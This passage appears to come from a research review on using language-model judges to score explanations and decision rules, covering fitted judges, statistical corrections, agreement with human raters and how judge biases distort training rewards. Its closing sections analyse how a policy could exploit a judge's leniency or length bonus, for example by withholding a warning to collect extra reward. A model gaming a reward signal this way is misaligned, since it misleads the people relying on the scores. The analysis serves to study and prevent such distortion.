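The second model also had to be checked against human raters, who compared the reasons for 300 failed explanations themselves. Its answers matched theirs 98.6% of the time. This is less impressive if the reasons matched in nearly all the pairs, because a model that always answered "same" would also do well. The second model belongs to the same family as the judge, so the two may make the same mistakes.

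Netflix then showed the explanations to viewers for five weeks, in a test with tens of millions of members. Viewing shifted 0.2% towards titles that were new to the member, and sessions that led to a successful play rose by 0.3%. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the test shows that explanations helped slightly. Netflix would have needed a third group, which saw explanations the judges hadn't checked, to find out what the judges contributed.

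A developer could fit a judge for heat rules in the same way. If a rater needed two minutes per rule to give a verdict and a reason, 900 rules would take 30 hours. That is less than the 50 hours people would need to score a single RBRL run, and the fitted judge could then score every later run.

### Training a judge to predict ratings

With tens of thousands of ratings, a developer can train the judge itself instead of rewording its instructions. Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, did this at Apple. Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. The explanations here are the judge's own, about the text that it scores:

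1. A large model, the teacher, assesses each text on a few criteria. For a summary these are accuracy, coherence and coverage. It writes a short explanation and a score for each.
2. A small model, the rating module, learns to predict the human rating from the text and the teacher's explanations.
3. Another small model, the explainer, learns to imitate the teacher's explanations.
4. The explainer then improves through reinforcement learning. It earns more reward when its explanation helps the rating module predict the human rating.
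5. The rating module trains again, this time on the explainer's own explanations.

The reward in the fourth step is

$$R(e)=\log p(r\mid x,y,e)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the text under assessment, $e$ the explanation and $r$ the rating that a person gave. Suppose a person rated a summary 5 out of 7. If the rating module gives that rating a probability of 0.2 after reading one explanation and 0.5 after reading another, the rewards are −1.61 and −0.69, so training favours the second. (In practice, Ghari and colleagues rescale the reward to keep it within fixed limits.) Yang and colleagues' reward for explaining a policy works similarly, but there the reader predicts the system's decision, whereas here it predicts a human opinion.

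The training data contained about 70,000 examples from three sources: summaries of Reddit posts, conversations in which people tried to get harmful instructions from an AI assistant, and readers' ratings of books. A separate version learned from ratings of AI-generated images. Some of the tests deliberately used unfamiliar material. The test summaries were of news articles, and the book test used only new books and new readers. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings.

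| Judge | Summaries | Harmful requests | Books | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Small model trained on ratings alone | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Small models, explainer imitates the teacher | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Small models, explainer also trained by reward | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The full method came first on every task, although its models are a small fraction of the teacher's size. Its narrow lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on summaries is within the margin of error, and much stronger general models have appeared since. Its clearest gain over the general models was on books, perhaps because a model can't work out readers' tastes from general knowledge. But a correlation of 0.35 is weak, so even the best available judge may match people's ratings poorly.

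Ghari and colleagues did not ask people whether the explanations were useful. They had another language model assess them, and it accepted 99.9% of those about books. When the researchers replaced the explanations for two of the criteria with generic statements, the model still accepted 84.6%, despite instructions to reject generic explanations. Ghari and colleagues acknowledge that this assessment lacks human validation, which is a serious gap for anyone who holds the third position. The rise in correlation doesn't show that the explanations help people, because training rewarded explanations that help the rating module, and those may not help a person.

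Both methods need human ratings of the kind of text the judge will score. Neither study covered rules like those in RBRL or used its fitted judge to train the system that writes the texts, though Kong and colleagues propose such training as a next step.

### Correcting an average from a small human sample

A developer who can't fit a judge can still correct its average score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare several ways to do this in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The simplest, from a method called prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average over all the texts and subtracts the average difference between its scores and the human ratings on a random sample of them.

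Suppose a judge scores 10,000 explanations as good (1) or bad (0), and its average is 0.82. On a random 200 that people also rate, the judge averages 0.80 and the raters 0.70. The corrected estimate is

$$0.82-(0.80-0.70)=0.72$$

The raters' average was 0.70, but the judge scored the 200 slightly lower than the rest, so the estimate is a little higher. The sample must be random. If the developer had picked 200 borderline explanations, the gap on those would be a poor estimate of the gap on the other 9,800.

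The correction repairs the average and leaves the individual scores as unreliable as before. The 200 explanations might divide like this (an invented split that fits the averages):

| | Raters: good | Raters: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 132 | 28 | 160 |
| Judge: bad | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Subtracting 0.10 from every score makes the judge's average match the raters'. But the 28 bad explanations that the judge scored 1 now score 0.90, and the 8 good ones that it scored 0 now score −0.10. Training uses these individual scores, so it would still reward the same mistakes. Subtracting a constant makes no difference in GRPO, and in RBRL it doesn't change which policy is best if every episode has the same length.

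*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a different remedy and found the same limit. A judge whose prompt contained mostly "yes" examples accepted far more answers than people did, with a gap of 29.5 percentage points on one benchmark. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual answers.

The judge's scores also add less precision than their number suggests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human ratings a corrected estimate is worth, using a refined version of the method that gives a poor judge less weight:

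$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-r^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts that people rated, $N$ the total number of texts, and $r$ the correlation between judge and raters. In the table $r$ is about 0.55, so adding ten thousand judge scores to the 200 human ratings gives about the same precision as 280 human ratings would. Arawjo recommends aiming for an $r^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with an $r^2$ below 0.2 not worth using. The judge in the table falls between these thresholds, with an $r^2$ of 0.30.

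Arawjo also recommends collecting at least 30 human ratings for each system being compared and keeping them separate from the data used to tune the judge. Even rewording the judge's prompt after looking at a few disagreements counts as tuning, because the judge will then look more accurate on those texts than it is on others. Kong and colleagues' 900 explanations would be unsuitable because they were used for tuning and because they contain far more failures than the system normally produces.

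The correction is needed even when the judge and human raters agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of finding a difference between two equally good systems was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because, when a judge makes few random errors, even a slight bias toward one system's style shows up clearly and looks like a real difference in quality.

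*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses the human sample to learn a curve that converts each judge score into the average rating people would give. If texts with a judge score of 0.9 get an average human rating of 0.75, every such text is given 0.75. Because the curve only rises, it changes the scores but can't reverse the order of two texts. The paper's recommended version also takes length into account, so it can lower the scores of long texts that the judge overrates. Two texts with the same judge score and the same length still get the same result, even if one is good and the other bad.

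They tested the method on 4,961 user prompts and five chatbot configurations. They used GPT-5 in place of human raters, so the results show how well the statistics work but not how well a judge matches people. Averaged over all settings, the method ordered 94.4% of pairs of configurations correctly, compared with 90.9% for raw judge scores. It improved the uncertainty estimates far more. The 95% confidence intervals based on raw scores missed the true value in all 50 runs, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as they should.

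Landesberg and Narayan also recommend auditing each new system with 50 to 200 ratings to check that the average gap between the converted scores and the ratings is still zero. The audit detected a deliberately unhelpful chatbot whose quality the method had overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy keeps changing during training, so one audit at the start would not be enough. An audit of the average can also miss errors that cancel out. If a judge scored explanations 0.2 too high on hot days and 0.2 too low on mild ones, and both kinds of day were equally common, the average gap would be zero. Checking the gap separately for different ranges of scores can reveal some of these errors.

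### Problems with human ratings

Fluent text persuades people too. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though the model's prediction was wrong. A judge fitted to human ratings would inherit this weakness.

Supporters of human ratings can reply by changing what they ask raters to do. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues for judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as probing a system, coordinating with it and repairing mistakes, rather than by its appeal or plausibility. Officials could replace the model reader in the hidden-action test and predict the system's decisions from a heat rule. Polished wording would not help them if it contained no information about what the system would do. This reply concedes a good deal to the second position, because the score now comes from testable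 predictions. The two sides would still disagree about whether a language model can make the predictions or a person must.

Raters also disagree with each other, and sometimes each of them is right. One official might explain a warning by the heat and another by the number of warnings left. *From Plausible to Actionable* therefore advises against treating a single human explanation as the correct one. Arawjo recommends combining LLM judges with human samples only when people would substantially agree with each other. If they wouldn't, a narrower question may help, since officials may disagree about whether a rule is "good" but agree about whether it names a threshold.

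Kong and colleagues use disagreement among human raters to set the standard for their judge. Each week at least three raters assess about 300 explanations, and the majority verdict counts as correct. On every measure, the judge can score at most two standard deviations below the raters' average. If three raters catch 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad explanations, the average is 90%, the standard deviation is 5 points, and the judge has to catch at least 80%. This avoids penalizing the judge for cases that people also find hard. But if the raters catch 95%, 80% and 65%, the judge needs to catch only 50%. Adding a fixed minimum would prevent careless rating from lowering the standard that far.

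Raters may read less carefully as they tire, which would make their later scores less reliable. Rating 200 explanations at a minute each takes over three hours, so dividing them among several people would be sensible. Repeating a few early explanations near the end would show whether a rater's standards had changed.

Experts and lay readers want different things from an explanation. A doctor may spot faulty reasoning behind technical terms that impress a patient. But Miller warns that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation helps lay users. If officials rate an explanation at 0.9 and residents rate it at 0.5, a judge fitted to the average of 0.7 is wrong for both groups. The developer has to decide who the explanation is for and recruit those people, or fit a separate judge for each group. Suh and colleagues found that many studies used college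 students to test explanations meant for specialists such as doctors and pilots, and that some had only two or three experts.

Small samples often miss rare failures. If one explanation in 500 contains a dangerous error, a set of 10,000 will contain about 20 such explanations, but a random sample of 200 has a 67% chance (0.998²⁰⁰) of containing none. A developer would need to check about 1,500 explanations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

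Human checks are more efficient when they focus on likely failures. Kong and colleagues' weekly sample favours newly added titles, and their experts wrote examples of faults that ordinary sampling rarely finds. Reading the explanations also revealed problems that were not visible in the agreement figures, such as comparisons between stand-up comedy specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Some explanations were confusing even though they met every required criterion. When such problems recur, the experts revise the guidelines for both raters and judges.

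The statistical correction requires a random sample, so it doesn't work on a targeted one unless the developer weights the explanations. If new titles are five times as likely to enter the sample, each should count one-fifth as much in the average. The developer needs to know how likely each explanation was to be chosen, so examples that experts wrote themselves have to be left out of the calculation.

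## How closely judges match people on rules and explanations

A developer who wants a judge to score heat-warning rules needs to know whether officials would score them similarly. The RBRL survey doesn't show this, because gpt-4o and the participants compared explanations and nobody rated the rules. The closest evidence comes from studies in which judges and people scored the same explanations of flower classifications, logical rules, offensive posts, software failures, court cases or diagnoses.

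Judges in these studies usually agree with people about large differences, such as whether there is an explanation at all. They are less dependable at choosing the better of two reasonable explanations, which a training reward often requires.

### Two kinds of explanation and none at all

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation*, trained a small neural network to tell two species of iris apart from four measurements. People and judges saw a flower's measurements, the average measurements of each species, and one of three things:

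- A LIME explanation, which lists how strongly each measurement pushed the network towards one species. For one flower, a petal length of 5.6 cm had a weight of 0.19 towards *virginica*, and no other measurement had a weight above 0.03.
- A similarity-based explanation, which shows similar flowers from the training data and the network's predictions for them.
- No explanation.

Participants first predicted the species, which gave an objective measure of accuracy. They then rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on how well they understood it, how satisfying, complete and useful they found it, and how much they trusted it. The 38 human participants were mainly researchers and students. The judges were GPT-4o and a small Mistral model with about 7 billion parameters, and each answered 38 times to match the number of people.

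People and both judges rated a missing explanation significantly lower than a real one on all five statements. People's ratings of the two real kinds, LIME and similarity-based, did not differ significantly on any statement, but GPT-4o's differed significantly on all five and Mistral's on four. A reward based on GPT-4o's ratings would therefore push a system towards one kind of explanation, although the people in the study had no clear preference.

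The table shows on how many of the five statements each judge's average rating differed significantly from the human average.

| Judge | LIME | Similarity-based | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Mistral | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Each judge matched people on only one of the two kinds of explanation. Even these matches are weak evidence of agreement because the test compares averages, which can be the same even when a judge and a group of people disagree about every flower.

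The judges' answers were also far more uniform than people's. The F statistics that Wang and colleagues report imply that the kind of explanation accounts for about 99% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings, but only about 30% in people's.

People's accuracy depended significantly on whether they had an explanation, but GPT-4o's didn't. GPT-4o could probably classify the flowers from the measurements alone, since a petal length of 5.6 cm is the average for *virginica* and well above the 4.3 cm average for the other species. Poché and colleagues found the same problem with model readers that solve the task themselves.

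Wang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are useful for rating explanations but are not yet ready to replace people. Both models are now old, so the result needed repeating with a stronger model.

### A newer judge and eight criteria

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to score explanations from 1 to 7 on eight criteria, such as clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much the explanation helps someone take the right next step). As a check, 48 people recruited online rated explanations of a prediction about whether one customer would cancel a service. Four of these explanations were text only, which gives 32 combinations of explanation and criterion. Across these, the rank correlation between the average human and average GPT-5.4 ratings was 0.69.

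For individual criteria, the correlation ranged from 1.00 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these figures exploratory because each is based on only four explanations. Four items have 24 possible orders, so a judge that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching people perfectly.

The pooled 0.69 has a less obvious weakness. Suppose people and a judge rate two explanations, A and B, on two criteria (the ratings are invented):

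| Criterion | Explanation | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A | 6 | 5 |
| Clarity | B | 5 | 6 |
| Actionability | A | 3 | 2 |
| Actionability | B | 2 | 3 |

The judge prefers the wrong explanation on both criteria, yet the rank correlation over the four rows is still 0.6, because the judge and the people both rate each explanation higher for clarity than for actionability. The same effect could account for much of the 0.69, since GPT-5.4's averages in the wider study differed greatly between criteria, from 5.70 for clarity to 2.89 for actionability.

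The comparison may also have understated how closely the judge matches people. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation in four roles (developer, data scientist, manager and non-technical user), and the researchers compared the average over these roles with the participants' ratings. In the wider study, the non-technical role gave simplicity ratings 1.3 to 1.8 points below the others. If most participants were laypeople, that role alone would have been a better match for them.

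Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also ran 9,988 of the prompts through two other judges. The rankings of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 correlated at 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the criterion. For overall interpretability, the rankings of Claude and Mistral Small 4, an open model, correlated at −0.02. Two judges whose rankings are uncorrelated can't both match people closely, because the squares of their correlations with the human ranking can't add up to more than 1. At most one of those correlations can exceed 0.71.

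GPT-5.4 and the participants agreed fairly well on faithfulness, with a correlation of 0.80 over the four explanations. In the same study, the researchers also took a larger set of explanations, removed the features that each explanation ranked as most important, and measured how much the model's output changed. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with that change. Supporters of prediction tests could cite this result as a reason to give the agreement with participants little weight.

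### Plain-English versions of logical rules

*Rule2Text* by Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025) is the study closest in subject to RBRL. It uses knowledge graphs, which are databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. A program searches the graph for logical rules, for example that a place whose accommodation type is "luxury resort" also has the price range "high end". These rules describe patterns in data rather than guiding a decision, as a heat rule does. They are hard to read because the relations have names like "/travel/accommodation/price_range", so a language model turns each rule into a sentence such as "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range."

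Three annotators with experience of formal logic rated these sentences from 1 to 5 for correctness and clarity. A correct sentence includes every part of the rule in the right logical order, and a clear one reads naturally and is easy to understand. The annotators didn't know which model had written each sentence, and they discussed a random sample of their ratings to find mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash's sentences were rated highest, averaging 4.67 for correctness and 4.70 for clarity, ahead of those by GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

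Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li then chose Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge as well. In a preliminary study, GPT-4o mini, unlike Gemini, had favoured its own sentences. The judge's prompt explains what each score means and includes three scored examples. It also includes factual questions for the judge to answer, such as whether every variable in the rule appears in the sentence and, if not, which are missing. In the prompt, the researchers told the judge not to write its own version, because it might then treat that version as correct even if it was wrong. The judge scored every sentence three times so that the researchers could check its consistency, and they used the average.

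They compared judge and annotators on sentences for 100 rules. The rank correlation was 0.69. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, this means that judge and annotators put about 75% of pairs in the same order, where guessing would give 50%. Krippendorff's alpha was lower, at 0.59. Alpha resembles kappa but also works for scales:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It falls when a judge is too strict or too lenient, while rank correlation doesn't.

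The lower figure matters because Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li propose to keep sentences with high scores as training examples and send those with low scores to people for correction. This depends on the scores themselves, so a lenient judge would let faulty sentences into the training data. The rank correlation is more relevant to a method like GRPO, which compares answers with one another. But it probably overstates how useful the judge would be there, because some of the rules are much harder to put into words than others. A judge can rank many pairs correctly by giving low scores to sentences about complicated rules, but that wouldn't help it choose between two sentences about the same rule.

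The more serious limitation for RBRL is that Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li left clarity out of the comparison because they considered it highly subjective. The annotators also rated whether each rule made sense, on a scale from 1 to 3, but the judge didn't. The 0.69 therefore supports using a judge to check a sentence against a source, such as an explanation against the rule it is meant to follow. The comparison didn't test whether a judge can tell a clear rule from a vague one.

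### Explanations that need offensive content

Some explanations have to mention unpleasant things. To explain why a post that uses "ginger" as an insult is offensive, a moderator has to say that it mocks people with red hair. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, tested whether automatic scores allow for this. Language models wrote three explanations for each of 30,899 social media posts:

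- one from the post alone;
- one from the post and a human label for how offensive it was;
- one that also used the group and stereotype that people had identified in the post.

Crowd workers ranked the three explanations for each of 200 posts by how well they captured its meaning. On average, they slightly preferred explanations with more context. They ranked the version with the stereotype above the version with only the label 59% of the time for offensive posts and 52% of the time for other posts.

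Vecchi and colleagues then scored the explanations with two general-purpose reward models, ArmoRM and URM, which are trained scorers rather than prompted judges. ArmoRM scored the version with the stereotype above the one with only the label in 28% of pairs, and URM did so in 23%. Both tended to score inoffensive wording higher than negative wording, and sanitised explanations received 37% more reward on average. A system trained on such rewards would learn to leave out why a post is offensive.

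Four prompted judges did even worse, choosing the version with the stereotype in only 11% of pairs on average. Ties may explain part of this, if the judges often gave two explanations the same score and the researchers counted that as a failure. Ties could also explain why Vecchi and colleagues describe the judges as favouring the version with the label over the one written from the post alone, although the judges preferred it in just 19% of pairs. The judges' scores were less closely related to offensive or negative wording than the reward models' scores were, so the evidence that sensitive content itself lowers the score is stronger for the reward models.

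Vecchi and colleagues trained a new reward model, HARM, to correct the problem, and it chose the version with the stereotype in 79% of pairs. They measured success against the intended order of the three versions, but people followed that order much less consistently. A model that reproduced the crowd's preferences would have scored 52% to 59%, so HARM probably overcorrects.

### Software failures, court cases and diagnoses

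High agreement can also come from a test with too few bad explanations. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) had 12 people with a software engineering background and three judges (gpt-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast) pass or fail 24 explanations of why a program had failed. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts matched individual people's, and how often people gave a pass.

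| Criterion | Average agreement of the judges | Human verdicts that were passes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Explains the causal chain clearly | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| Suggests concrete next steps | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Is brief | 57.9% | 58.3% |

On each of the four criteria, a program that passed everything would have matched people more often than the average judge did, although Porbeck and colleagues consider the judges a reliable stand-in for people on the first three. Grok came close to passing everything. It passed every explanation on the next-steps criterion and so matched people 90.3% of the time there. Kappa calculated from the published shares is between −0.02 and 0.16 for every judge on every criterion.

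This doesn't prove the judges were bad. The study's consistency figures imply that no explanation got a failing grade from most people on any of the first three criteria, so the study couldn't show whether the judges would catch a bad one. Agreement can fall sharply on harder material. In one medical study from the review by Li and colleagues, the kappa between Claude Opus 4.6 and human annotators was 0.78 on original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones.

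Porbeck and colleagues also report a result that supports using judges. They scored thousands of explanations on six criteria, four of them assessed by a judge, and gave the explanations to a model that tried to repair the program. In one set of tests with DeepSeek, repairs succeeded 89% of the time with the highest-scoring quarter of explanations, 34% with the lowest-scoring quarter, and 50% without an explanation. The scores seem to contain useful information, though part of the gap may be because easy faults are easier both to explain and to repair.

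In law, the test material had many bad explanations, and agreement was still low. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) used ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Two automatic methods and one legal expert selected passages to justify the finding that a state had violated someone's rights. A second expert decided whether each set of passages supported that finding and was sufficient to reach it. The automatic methods often produced fragments such as "stated that, based", and the second expert usually rejected them on both criteria.

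Three open models, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, judged the same 30 sets. Their agreement with the expert, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, and the highest kappa had a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Showing the judges some of the expert's own assessments raised Gemma's kappa for sufficiency from −0.03 to 0.20 but lowered Llama's from 0.40 to 0.30. These models are far behind current ones, so the results are a poor guide to how well current models would judge.

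The most favourable figures come from medicine. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of several language models scored diagnoses that expert panels had also scored. Their scores for the quality of the reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.66. A second human panel's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with the experts', but that panel rescored 30 cases, while the jury scored 300. With so few cases, the second panel's correlation could plausibly be between about −0.06 and 0.60. The jury still probably matched the experts better than the second panel did.

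Other studies show that judges and people agree on which method is better overall. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians and a judge both preferred the paper's explanations of a clinical prediction model to the alternatives. Yang and colleagues had a similar result for explanations of trained policies. Like He and colleagues' averages for whole explainers, these results don't show whether judges and people agree on individual texts.

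The table compares the studies that report more than an overall winner.

| Study | Object scored | Raters | Judge | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Explanations of a flower classifier | 38 volunteers | GPT-4o, small Mistral model | Difference between average ratings | Match on a missing explanation being worst, but not on the two real kinds |
| Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues | Four explanations of a customer prediction | 48 people recruited online | GPT-5.4 | Rank correlation | 0.69 pooled; −0.89 to 1.00 by criterion |
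| Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li | Plain-English versions of logical rules | 3 trained annotators | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rank correlation; alpha | 0.69; 0.59 (correctness only) |
| Vecchi and colleagues | Explanations of offensive posts | Crowd workers | Two reward models; four prompted judges | Preference for the stereotype version over the label version | People 52–59%; reward models 23–28%; judges 11% |
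| Porbeck and colleagues | 24 explanations of software failures | 12 people with software training | gpt-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok-4.1-fast | Agreement; kappa | 57–90%; −0.02 to 0.16 |
| *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* | 30 sets of passages from court cases | 1 legal expert | Llama 3.1, Mixtral, Gemma 2 | Kappa | −0.23 to 0.40 |
| *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* | Diagnostic reasoning | Expert panels | Jury of language models | Rank correlation | 0.66 |

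The results can't be ranked, because a kappa of 0.40 and a rank correlation of 0.69 measure different things on different material.

### Criteria, experts and the ceiling on agreement

Separate agreement figures for each criterion would be more useful than one overall figure, because a developer could then drop the criteria on which the judge fails. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared judges' and people's scores for explanations of how parts of a language model work. On whether the plan for testing the explanation was sound, the kappa between judges and people was only 0.48, and people also agreed less with one another. The researchers therefore left that criterion out of their benchmark's official scores. Good agreement on one task also doesn't guarantee good agreement on another. Kong and colleagues warn that their 98.6%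 agreement on whether two reasons match is no evidence that their main judge does equally well at scoring explanations.

A low figure may also be the raters' fault. If human ratings contain a lot of random error, even an ideal judge can't match them closely:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{judge}}\,R_{\text{raters}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that error-free scores would have, and each $R$ is a reliability, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no random error. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), clinicians and laypeople rated language models' medical reasoning. The average rating of five clinicians had a reliability of 0.49, so even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.70. For a single clinician, the reliability is roughly 0.16 and this maximum correlation is 0.40. Raising the maximum to 0.90 would take about 22 clinicians per answer.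 Ten laypeople together were about as reliable as the five clinicians.

The formula also explains how a jury of models can match experts better than a second human panel does. Averaging several judges removes some of their random error, which raises $R_{\text{judge}}$.

For the logical rules, the highest correlation the judge could reach with the annotators is unknown. If the annotators' average scores had a reliability of 0.5, the judge's 0.69 would be almost the best possible result. If the reliability was 0.9, the maximum would be 0.95 and the judge could improve considerably. The annotators seem to have found close comparisons hard in an earlier part of the study. When they chose the better of two sentences about the same rule, all three agreed on 48% of the rules. This means that two annotators agreed about 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

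The choice of raters matters as much as their number. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges' ratings of summaries with those of experts and crowd workers. The judges agreed with the experts much more closely than the crowd workers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. Using the crowd's ratings as the standard would have penalized the judges for being closer to the experts. On fluency, both the judges and the crowd disagreed with the experts.

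Experts don't automatically agree with each other, though. Before the court study began, four legal experts worked through 12 pilot decisions in several rounds, revising their guidelines until they had settled questions such as what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion. Assessing ten cases then cost thousands of euros.

A test for heat rules would take less work, because the rules are short. A developer could take 60 simulated days with five candidate rules each and ask three public health officials to answer the judge's three questions about all 300 rules. At 30 seconds per answer, this would take each official seven and a half hours. The sample should include vague rules and rules that would waste warnings, to test whether the judge detects these faults. The developer should compare the judge with the officials separately for each question and within each day, since the policy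 only chooses among rules for the same day.

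## Which errors in judge scores distort a reward

If officials and a judge scored the same 300 heat rules, they would disagree about many, but only some of those disagreements would affect training. A policy learns which candidate to prefer from the differences between their rewards. An error that raises every candidate's score equally does not change those differences, but a much smaller error that favours one kind of rule can give the worse rule the higher reward.

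A simple model of a judge's score separates these errors:

$$J_i=q_i+c+b\,\ell_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the score that rule $i$ deserves, $c$ is an amount the judge adds to every score, $\ell_i$ is the number of words in the rule, $b$ is a bonus per word, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. For two rules A and B, the difference is

$$J_A-J_B=(q_A-q_B)+b(\ell_A-\ell_B)+(\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B)$$

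The constant $c$ drops out, but the bonus for length and the random error remain.

### Leniency

Suppose rule A deserves 0.8 and rule B deserves 0.6. A lenient judge that adds 0.1 to every score gives them 0.9 and 0.7, so A still leads by 0.2. RBRL's compatibility question always got a yes, so it also added the same amount to every score.

Leniency matters near the top of a scale. If A should score 0.8 and B should score 0.6, but the judge adds 0.3 to each and scores can't exceed 1, A gets 1.0 and B gets 0.9, which halves A's lead. If the judge adds 0.4, both get 1.0.

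A judge can also distort the reward if it is more lenient in some situations than in others and the policy can influence which situations arise. Suppose the judge gives every rule an extra 0.1 on days when warnings remain, perhaps because rules are easier to apply then. All five candidates on a given day get the same bonus, but a policy that holds on to its last warning for another 20 days receives the bonus every day, for a total of about 1.2 at a discount factor of 0.95. That is three times the environment reward of 0.40 assumed earlier for a warning, so the policy could learn to stay silent on a day when it should warn.

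### Length

Suppose rule A is "Warn when the heat index is above 105 °F and at least three warnings remain", which has 15 words, and rule B takes 45 words to give a vaguer condition and a reminder that heat is dangerous. If the judge adds 0.01 per word to scores of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, A gets 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95 and B gets 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05, so the worse rule scores higher.

With a length bonus of 0.01 per word, a lead of 0.2 reverses once the worse rule is more than 20 words longer. If the lead were only 0.05, six extra words would reverse it. RBRL's five candidates all come from one model and may often be close in quality, so even a small bonus could decide many choices.

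Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *TrustJudge* how much an answer's length can affect a judge's verdict. They trained two versions of a small Llama model, each on preferences from a different scoring method, and compared them on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4o as judge. One version won 24.2% of its comparisons and the other 20.9%, a gap of 3.2 points before rounding. After the benchmark's correction for length, the gap fell to 1.4 points. For a small Qwen model, the same correction reduced the gap from 3.7 to 1.7 points. Some of the longer answers may have deserved to win, so the correction could also be removing real differences in quality.

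A developer can measure the length bonus for heat rules by taking 100 rules, adding 30 words to each that don't change its meaning, and having the judge score both versions. If the padded versions score 0.3 higher on average, the bonus is 0.01 per word.

### Random error and averaging

Random error can also make the worse rule win, but it has no consistent direction. If the errors are independent across calls, averaging the scores from $n$ calls divides the typical error by $\sqrt{n}$. The bonus for length is the same in every call, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

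The table shows how often rule B would beat rule A if each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Calls averaged per rule | B wins, no length bonus | B wins, 0.01 per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 64% |
| 4 | 8% | 76% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 92% |

Averaging nearly eliminates the wrong choice when there is no bonus, but makes it more likely when there is one, because the random error was the only reason that A sometimes won. Training has a similar effect, since a policy effectively averages the judge's scores over thousands of steps. A noisy judge may therefore be a better source of reward than a more consistent but biased one.

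### Order and contradictory verdicts

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer whichever text comes first, or second, in a comparison. Its effect depends on how the developer orders the texts. If the order is random, the bias mostly adds noise. If short rules always come before long ones, it favours rules of one length, as a length bonus does. If the candidate always comes first and a fixed reference second, a judge that prefers the first text gives every candidate the same advantage, but more candidates then beat the reference and get the same reward.

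The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Wang and colleagues tested whether verdicts reached this way are consistent with each other, using chatbot answers to 580 questions. They looked for circles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats or ties with A, and for broken ties, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. At least one of these problems appeared in 11.7% of all sets of four answers with GPT-4o as judge, and in 7.2% with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model.

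Most of the problems involved ties, and some of those ties probably came from the remedy of judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts differ. Suppose a judge gives A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The two verdicts differ, so the pair is recorded as a tie, even though the judge gives A a 55% chance on average. It is also not always a mistake for a judge to tie A with B and B with C but prefer A to C. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, each difference may be too small to notice while the difference between A and C is not. Careful human raters would produce some of these results too.

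Wang and colleagues' solution is to add up the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner:

| | A better | Tie | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B first | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
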